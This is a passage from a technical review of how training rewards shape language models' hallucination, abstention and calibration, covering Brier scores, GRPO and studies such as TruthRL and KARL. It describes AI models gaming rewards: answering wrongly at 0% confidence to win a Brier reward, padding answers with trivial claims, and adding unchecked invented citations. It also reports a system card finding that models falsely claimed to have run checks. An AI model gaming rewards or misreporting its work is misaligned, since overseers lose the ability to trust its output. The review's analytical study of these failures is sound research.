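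Developers can get the same threshold without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t = L/(1 + L) for an abstention. If the penalty L is 3, abstaining earns 75% credit. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2.) Basic GRPO would treat the two versions identically, because its advantage calculation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

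Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Without it, no single model can be best for every penalty unless it is always right, because the best level of caution depends on the penalty. With it, a model can guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. When the prompt told both OpenAI models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier deficit had come from abstaining and not from having less knowledge.

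### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how confident it is. The reward then has to make honesty pay. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Let q be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As a reward, the score is:

1 − (q − y)²

If an answer has a chance p of being right and a stated confidence of q, the expected reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². Only the last term depends on q, so the expected reward is highest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The table shows an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

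| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The squaring matters because if the reward fell in proportion to the distance between q and y, reporting an honest 70% would earn 0.58 on average, while falsely claiming certainty would earn 0.70.

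Under a right-or-wrong reward, the same answer earns 0.70 on average whatever confidence the model states. Two copies of a correct answer, one marked "50% sure" and the other "99% sure", get the same reward, so training does not systematically favor either. Stated confidence may still drift because the same weights produce both the answer and the confidence, but the reward does not correct that drift.

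If a developer uses the Brier score alone as the reward, a model can earn the full reward of 1 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem with measuring calibration, where a model that is always wrong, and always says so, has no calibration error but hallucinates every time. Adding a point for a correct answer fixes the reward. It becomes 1 + y − (q − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated confidence. If the model honestly states its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 1 + p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly.

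This combined reward is closely related to the abstention rule. Suppose a scorer picks the threshold t at random between 0 and 1, treats the model as answering whenever q is above t, and gives it t for abstaining. The average score over all thresholds is:

qy + (1 − q²)/2 = ½[1 + y − (q − y)²]

This is half the combined reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) notes the general result behind it, that proper scores are mixtures of threshold scores. A developer who trains a model to report its confidence honestly doesn't have to choose a penalty beforehand. The same model could serve a hospital that hides answers below 90% confidence and a search engine that hides those below 50%.

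### What the theory leaves open

The arithmetic identifies the best policy for a given reward, but a trained model may not reach it. The p in the formulas is the model's chance of being right on a question, and the rule is only useful if the model can distinguish questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time but can't make this distinction, no penalty will make it selective. Its best policy is to answer every question when the penalty is 1 and to abstain on every question when the penalty is 3.

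Training can also get stuck at constant abstention. If a model starts below the threshold on most questions, the quickest way to raise its reward is to abstain on everything. Once every sampled answer to a question is an abstention, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so the model cannot learn from them whether the question was worth answering. Moon cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning collapsed in this way.

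Telling a model the scoring rule is not enough to make it follow the rule. Moon tested 12 checkpoints from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the wording that Kalai and colleagues proposed. With 75% credit for abstaining, all 12 scored lower than they would have by abstaining every time. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold had almost no effect. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when the rate should have risen.

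Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this failure. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold, scoring 0.04 on a scale where perfect rule-following is 1. Larger models do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, although at penalties of 3 and 9 all of them would have scored higher by always abstaining. Training on the rule has helped only partly. Moon trained one model, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, but it did not consistently follow thresholds missing from its training. Another version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because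 its decisions did not match the rule closely enough.

A second gap matters more for fabrication: a model's expected reward for answering depends on the chance that the verifier accepts the answer, which may differ from the chance that it is true. Suppose a model can offer only an invented case, and the verifier accepts such inventions 80% of the time. With a penalty of 3, citing the case scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, which beats abstaining. With a penalty of 9, abstaining would score better. But if the verifier's register is incomplete and it accepts only 85% of real cases, then with the same penalty, citing a case that the model knows to be real would also score worse than abstaining, at −0.5 on average.

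The truth of a claim that the verifier never checks doesn't affect the reward, just as stated confidence doesn't affect a right-or-wrong reward. A genuine quotation and an invented one receive the same reward, so training doesn't directly discourage the invented one. If quotations of either kind make a judging model more likely to accept the answer, training will favour adding them. Theory alone can't predict how far fabrication will shift into unchecked claims, because that depends on how well the model's habits carry over from the checked parts of an answer.

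Developers must also choose a penalty that suits the use. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an acronym's expansion with inventing an elevator's weight limit. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets the penalty at 4 for assistants that answer from a company's documents, on the view that they should answer only when at least 80% confident. That threshold may suit an office help desk, but a court filing probably needs a higher one. Stating the penalty in the prompt makes a test fair, but the penalty may still be wrong for the use, and Kalai and colleagues accept that real users rarely specify a threshold.

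### Would changing the grading be enough?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make the most direct published objection in *Incentives or Ontology?*, where they argue that hallucination is built into the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their view, a transformer learns which words go together but has no representation of what it knows, so its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, not whether a statement is true. It must always produce a continuation, so rewards can change the style of its output but can't give it a basis for abstaining. They conclude that only an outside checker can stop hallucination. They report that their own checker, the Licensing Oracle, prevented every false answer in their tests by blocking claims it could not validate against a structured body of facts.

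Part of this argument fails because even a model that must always produce text can abstain by writing "I don't know." The claim that models have no usable sense of what they know also conflicts with the SimpleQA results. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to attempt. When told to guess, it answered nearly everything, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its performance on the questions it had originally attempted stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9% of those it had previously declined, so its abstentions were far from random. Naboulsi's probe, which could distinguish real citations from fabricated ones inside a small model, also suggests that some usable signal exists.

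Ackermann and Emanuilov are more convincing when they say that rewards can't supply missing facts. A model that has never read a judge's birthday can learn to abstain, but penalties can't teach it the date. An outside checker is a sensible safeguard where a reliable register exists, though it can't verify claims that the register doesn't cover. Developers can use the same checker to set rewards during training and to block answers afterwards, so they don't have to choose between the two.

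Kalai and colleagues argue that better models with web search will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. Right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* reports that the researcher Wei Xing expects users to abandon models that follow the proposal, which Xing estimates might answer "I don't know" about a third of the time. Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, replies that people want clear answers but not wrong ones, though he agrees that an overcautious model is of little use. But the share of abstentions depends on the penalty and on how much the model knows, and a lawyer facing sanctions might well accept more of them than a casual user would.

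The evidence that grading causes hallucinations to persist is also incomplete. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it cut accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, but raised the score with an error penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer would therefore reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they penalised errors. That supports their claim about developers' incentives, but they did not train a model in the experiment. In Naboulsi's study, most of the rise in fabricated citations had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any reward was applied. New rewards might therefore have to undo a habit the model learned by imitation.

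Velldal also doubts that the proposal suits long, open-ended tasks such as summarising research. Kalai and colleagues can fit such tasks into their framework by counting an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but they accept that degrees of error would be more natural. This strict rule gives poor incentives. If an answer makes 30 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the answer has only a 21% chance of being error-free, so with a penalty of 1 the model should refuse to write it. Scoring each claim separately would let the model keep all 30, even with a penalty of 9. But every further claim above the threshold would then raise the expected score, so the model could gain by padding its answer with safe, trivial statements.

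## Training with right-or-wrong rewards

In theory, a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else encourages models to guess, since abstaining is never rewarded. Models trained this way do abstain less. But models also abstain less after being trained only to imitate worked reasoning, and sometimes when they reason for longer, so the reward is only part of the explanation.

### Maths problems with no answer

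Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often models refuse unanswerable questions before and after this kind of training. They started with about 40,000 competition maths problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, ask about something the problem never mentions, or remove the question itself. It could leave a problem unchanged if no edit would look plausible.

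In one of the original problems, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so it has many possible answers. A model trained only on ordinary problems made up the assumption that there were 18 numbers on the board, then used correct algebra to get 37.

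Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's alterations and found about 13% faulty. If a faulty problem can still be solved, training rewards "I don't know" and gives nothing for the right answer. The two reviewers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 246 altered problems used for testing are more reliable, because people verified all of them.

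The researchers trained four open models with PPO: Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was:

reward = 1 if k × c = 1, and 0 otherwise

Here k is 1 for an answerable problem and −1 for an unanswerable one. The value of c is 1 for a correct answer, −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. So "I don't know" earns 0 on an answerable problem, the same as a wrong answer.

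Standard training used only answerable problems, so "I don't know" was never rewarded. After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the problems in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems, before training and only 8% after. Any substantive answer to such a problem is a hallucination, so training raised the model's hallucination rate, which was already about 70%, to 92%.

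Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, followed by the result with the 10% mix.

| Model | Altered competition problems refused | UMWP problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
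| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell only slightly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost between 0 and 7 percentage points on five sets of solvable problems, with the largest drop on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

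The refusal rates for factual questions look even better, but they are hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues tested only factual questions that have no answer, such as where all aliens are located. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%. To show that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, as they conclude, Shi and colleagues would also have needed to test answerable factual questions.

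### Why the share of unanswerable problems matters

The reward formula explains much of the effect of the mix of answerable and unanswerable problems. Suppose a model can't tell whether a problem is answerable. Let u be the share of unanswerable problems in the training data, and p the model's chance of solving a problem that has an answer. Saying "I don't know" earns u on average, and attempting an answer earns (1 − u)p. Refusing therefore earns more when p is below u/(1 − u).

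| Unanswerable share of training data | Refuse if the chance of solving the problem is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

When only 1% of the training problems are unanswerable, refusing is almost never worthwhile unless the model can recognise them, and in the experiment this mix changed little. When 50% are unanswerable, a model that couldn't recognise them would earn the most reward by refusing everything. The trained models didn't refuse everything, so they must have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable problems. But some became less accurate on solvable problems. Compared with training on no unanswerable problems, average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refused few unanswerable problems until they made up 30% of its training data.

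The two instruction-tuned models learned to refuse within about 50 training steps when the mix was 10% or more. This speed suggests that they could already detect many unanswerable problems and needed only a reward for refusing them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports this interpretation, finding that reasoning models' internal activity reflects whether a problem can be solved, even when they answer an unsolvable one.

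### Imitation also reduces abstention

The comparison by Tu and colleagues showed that training other than reinforcement learning can also make models attempt more questions. The table gives their results for ordinary and reasoning models. The distilled models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, and the other reasoning models went through reinforcement learning. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. Accuracy and calibration error cover only the questions that all the compared models of the same size attempted.

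| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Distilled 14B | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement learning 14B | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Distilled 32B | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement learning 32B | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
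| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

Tu and colleagues call the drop in unattempted questions "attempt inflation". The counts are comparable only within a family, because the families had different question sets. They also include responses from which no answer could be extracted, so some "unattempted" questions may be formatting failures rather than abstentions.

In the Qwen families, nearly all of the drop in unattempted questions came with distillation. At 14 billion parameters, the model trained with reinforcement learning left one more question unattempted than the distilled model. Neither kind of training made the Qwen models more accurate on shared questions, and both worsened calibration. DeepSeek-R1 improved on both measures, so attempting more questions doesn't have to make a model less accurate or worse calibrated on the questions it would have answered anyway.

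These results don't fully rule out the reward as a cause of the drop, because the distilled models imitated R1, which had been trained with right-or-wrong rewards. If R1 rarely abstained, its students would have few abstentions to copy. Distilling from a teacher never trained with such rewards would show how much of the drop comes from imitation.

Whether reasoning training also makes models less accurate seems to depend on how developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

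| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Imitation alone | Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |

All four models trained with both methods were more accurate than their counterparts on both sets. Most of those trained with only one method were less accurate on at least one set. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, had the largest drop, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues found that models trained with one method often got stuck repeating flawed reasoning, and that those trained with reinforcement learning alone also tended to give answers that didn't match their reasoning.

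However, a model that attempts more questions can become more accurate and still hallucinate more, so R1's higher accuracy is compatible with the attempt inflation that Tu and colleagues found.

### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or no known answer, and others leave out essential information. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the missing information counts as abstaining. A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

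The headline result, that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, comes from a distilled version of Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1. Both models learned to reason by imitation, so the result supports the finding about distillation but provides little evidence about training with a verifier.

The tests on Tülu 3 are better evidence about the reward's effect because they compare checkpoints from successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly increased abstention, and RLVR then reduced it. However, supervised fine-tuning had sharply reduced abstention on questions that lacked essential context. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions.

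RLVR affected abstention and fabricated citations differently. In Naboulsi's study, the same stage of Tülu 3's training barely changed the rate of fabricated citations. A model can become more likely to attempt an impossible maths problem without becoming more likely to invent a paper, so neither rate is a safe substitute for the other.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long a model could reason, without changing its training. They cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and forced it to answer. With longer reasoning, the model was more accurate on solvable maths problems. On unanswerable ones, it abstained less often in one dataset and about as often in another. The distilled Llama model behaved similarly, but OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results when they varied its reasoning effort.

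A model that reasons for longer has more chances to fill a gap with an assumption, like the 18 numbers on the blackboard. The model often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for definite answers cause this. But s1.1 imitated another model, and such a reward could have affected it only through that model.

Long reasoning can also help. Yao and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy on TriviaQA from 61.1% to 65.1%. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated less on legal questions when it reasoned first. Extra reasoning seems most harmful when a question has no answer.

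### Errors inside the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through false reasoning, and a reward for the final answer reinforces both. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this increases hallucination. On three benchmarks, they found higher hallucination rates in six reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts. For example, DeepSeek-R1 gave truthful answers to 45.2% of questions on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

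Some of the scores are too low to reflect hallucination alone. In the HaluEval benchmark, a model chooses which of two answers is correct, so random guessing should score 50%. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.6%, probably because it failed to give a usable choice on many questions, which is a formatting problem. Four of the six reasoning models were distilled, so the comparison again measures the effect of imitation more than the effect of the reward.

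Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation for why a right-or-wrong reward might cause hallucinations. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, a simple reinforcement learning method learns nothing from 99 of every 100 samples and makes a large update on the other one. The standard deviation of the update is about ten times its average, so learning is unstable. A model that is always wrong learns nothing, which is also true under GRPO. They add that a model has to vary its outputs to find rare correct answers, and that this variety increases the risk of hallucination.

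This is a better explanation of why a model might fail to improve on hard questions than of why it would hallucinate more, since a model with no learning signal doesn't change. The argument about variety is also doubtful, because Tu and colleagues cite evidence that RLVR can make a model's outputs less varied. Li and Ng leave abstention out of their analysis, but a simpler reason for hallucinations to increase is that the model gets no reward for saying "I don't know."

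Their proposed remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning against evidence from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 if the evidence does neither. The total reward is:

reward = 1 or 0 for the final answer + average score of the sentences

The method then changes how GRPO uses the reward, so that training can discourage a false step in a successful answer and preserve a true step in a failed one. Sentences that the evidence contradicts get a negative advantage even when the answer's advantage is positive, and sentences that the evidence supports get a positive advantage even when the answer's is negative.

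Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 factual questions with evidence. Its score rose from 48% to 83% on HaluEval and from 65.2% to 89.5% on a set of school maths problems. Part of the HaluEval gain may come from the model learning to give a usable choice. Stronger evidence is that the method beat plain GRPO on both HaluEval and maths when trained on the same data, so checking the steps seems to help beyond the extra training.

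*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) argues that methods like this don't penalise false steps precisely enough. Averaging does hide false steps, since an answer with nine supported sentences and one contradicted sentence still earns 1.8 out of a possible 2. But the paper understates the effect of reversing the advantage, which targets the false sentence directly.

For fabrication, a bigger weakness is that neutral sentences score 0. Suppose an answer gives the correct year for *Zicherman* and adds a sentence citing *Varghese*, an invented case. Wikipedia is unlikely to contradict that sentence, so it would count as neutral and keep the answer's positive advantage. The method discourages statements that conflict with the evidence, but it can still reinforce an invention that the evidence doesn't mention.

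### Overconfidence from the training algorithm

The method that turns rewards into updates can also make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events, such as a strong change in a cell after a gene is switched off. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, this reward favours honest predictions, yet models trained with GRPO became badly overconfident.

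This happens because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two predictions, 70% and 90%. The table shows the advantage of the overconfident 90% prediction.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dividing | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| After dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the large penalty for being confidently wrong outweighs the more frequent small gains. The division makes the penalty and the gain the same size, so training favours the overconfident prediction.

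In a simulation, GRPO pushed predictions to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. Its calibration error was 0.24 in the simulation and 0.29 on the gene experiments. PPO and a version of GRPO without the division kept the error below 0.01 in the simulation and at or below 0.04 on the gene experiments. All the methods were about equally accurate when Bereket and Leskovec counted only whether a prediction fell on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

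This reward scores stated probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show what GRPO does with a right-or-wrong reward. It also can't explain the lower abstention in the hallucination tax study or in Tülu 3's RLVR stage, because both used PPO.

### How much the reward explains

The hallucination tax study and the Tülu 3 checkpoints are the best evidence that right-or-wrong rewards reduce abstention, because each provides a comparison of the same model before and after training. They don't fully separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training questions. Shi and colleagues used one reward formula throughout, but after training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 2% of altered problems with one set of questions and 90% with the other.

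The effect of a right-or-wrong reward on hallucination depends on the training questions. If they all have answers, "I don't know" never earns a reward. Developers can change this by adding unanswerable questions or by giving credit for abstaining on ordinary ones. Adding unanswerable questions mainly teaches a model to spot questions that nobody could answer, but a lawyer asking about an obscure case needs a model that abstains when the case exists and the model doesn't know it.

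Imitation has a separate and sometimes larger effect, as seen in the Qwen models. Long reasoning can reduce abstention without a change in training, though the evidence comes from only a few models. To measure these effects together, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without imitation and with and without credit for abstention, then test each copy at several reasoning lengths. They would also need to count invented sources, since most of these studies measure only abstention or accuracy.

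### OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-6

In a well-known example of this problem, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, April 2025) reported that the reasoning model o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more false ones. This fits the figures if the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions, since o1 then left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. But o3 was also less reliable when it answered, giving 56 wrong answers for every 100 right ones, compared with 34 for o1. That gap is smaller than the hallucination rates alone suggest. OpenAI changed more than the reward between the two models and said the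 cause needed more research.

The trend did not continue with GPT-5-mini's reasoning version, which OpenAI describes as the successor to o4-mini. It abstained far more often than o4-mini in the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues. Both models learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so this training doesn't by itself prevent a model from abstaining.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and measures how often a new model makes any error or repeats the reported one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI deliberately selected difficult conversations, so the error rates can't be compared with those for o1 and o3. The results also don't show whether a model made fewer errors because it answered more accurately or because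 it abstained more often.

The same card measures false reports about the model's own work, such as claiming to have run a check when it hasn't. On coding tasks chosen to provoke such reports, GPT-5.6 Sol made them about four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI says it improved Astra's alignment through changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so the gain can't be credited to the reward alone. But unit tests would not have caught these false reports, because they check only the code.

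## Training with rewards for abstention or stated confidence

Developers can remove the incentive to guess by changing the reward as well as the training questions. They can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, or have the model state its confidence and reward it for doing so honestly. Suppose one of these methods cuts a model's wrong answers from 40 in every 100 questions to 20. The model may now answer the other 20 questions correctly, or it may abstain on them. Abstaining spares users 20 errors but gives them no new correct answers, and the model may also have stopped answering questions it used to get right. The hallucination rate is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

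### Three rewards for abstention

The simplest design gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this design with one that scores abstentions as wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 20, a method called reinforced hesitation. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards abstention only if none of the answers sampled for the same question is right.

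| Reward | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reinforced hesitation, penalty L | +1 | 0 | −L |
| KARL, if any sampled answer is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| KARL, if none is right | – | +1 | −1 |

Under GRPO, credit for abstention matters most on questions the model can't yet answer. Suppose the model samples one abstention and one wrong answer. If both score −1, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the abstention scores 0, its advantage is +1 and the wrong answer's is −1, so training favours abstaining.

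### TruthRL with and without documents

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, both with and without retrieved documents. A larger language model judged the answers. The table shows the Llama model's results on CRAG.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents, before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| With documents, two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
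| With documents, TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Without documents, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Without documents, two-valued reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Without documents, TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

When the model was given documents, TruthRL cut wrong answers by 24 percentage points, while right answers rose by about 8 points and abstentions by 16. The credit for abstention can't explain the rise in right answers, because training with the two-valued reward raised them even more. Compared with two-valued training, TruthRL produced 20 points fewer wrong answers and 4 points fewer right ones.

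When the model had no documents, the whole reduction came from abstention, and the model gave slightly fewer right answers than before training. This makes sense because training can teach a model to find answers in a document, but not to recall facts it never learned. The Qwen model's share of right answers fell further, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

On questions that ask the model to compare two things, such as which is larger, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5% and right ones rose from 49.5% to 68.9%. Here the rise in right answers accounts for most of the fall in wrong ones. Wei and colleagues don't report results for the two-valued reward on these questions, so training with that reward might have done as well. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

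Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same formula as that reward. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, the +0.5 version would score 3.1 and the 0 version −1.6. This fits the theory, since a reward of 0.5 for abstaining favors abstaining below 75% confidence, the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers with 0 for abstaining.

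The verifier mattered more than any of these choices. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judging model with a simple rule-based verifier, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a verifier probably rejects many right answers because of their wording. As the theory predicts, these errors can make abstaining earn more reward than giving an answer the model knows.

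### Raising the penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. They used Qwen3.5-4B for the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B for MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

| Penalty | MATH: right | Wrong | Abstained | MedMCQA: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
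| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | under 1% | under 1% | 99.6% |

Right answers fall at every step, so none of the overall reduction in wrong answers comes from wrong answers becoming right. On MATH, a penalty of 1 nearly halves the wrong answers and lowers right answers by less than one point, though about a quarter of the reduction in wrong answers comes from fewer badly formatted answers. A penalty of 10 lowers wrong answers by 9 points and right answers by 26.

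The medical model loses many more right answers. A penalty of 1 lowers its rate of wrong answers by 28 percentage points and its rate of right answers by 18. With a penalty of 5, it answers only about 7% of questions, and 87% of those answers are right. The same pattern appeared on MedQA, a set of longer clinical cases that the model had not been trained on, where a penalty of 2 cut wrong answers from 47.5% to 7.1% and right answers from 52.5% to 18.9%.

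To check whether the models abstained on suitable questions, Mohamadi and colleagues gave the skipped questions to the version trained with no penalty. This no-penalty model was right 88.5% of the time on MATH overall, but 34% of the time on the problems that the penalty-1 model mostly abstained on. It was right 75% of the time on the problems that the penalty-10 model abstained on, so most of that model's abstentions withheld an answer that the no-penalty model would have got right.

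Passing each abstention to a model trained with a lower penalty can recover some of these answers. A chain of models with penalties from 10 down to 0 got 90.0% of MATH problems right and 10.0% wrong, using an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. The no-penalty model alone got 88.5% right and 11.4% wrong, so the chain turned wrong answers into right ones on only about 1.5% of problems. Without the no-penalty model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, nearly the same as the penalty-1 model alone.

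### KARL and early over-abstention

Gao and colleagues found that a fixed three-valued reward can make a model abstain too much before it has had time to learn. They trained the same two 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as Wei and colleagues on 19,200 short factual questions from Natural Questions. Early in training, most of the groups that provided a training signal about abstention contained only abstentions and wrong answers. An abstention always has a positive advantage in such a group, so the model abstained more and tried fewer answers that might have been right. With 64 questions per update, it soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

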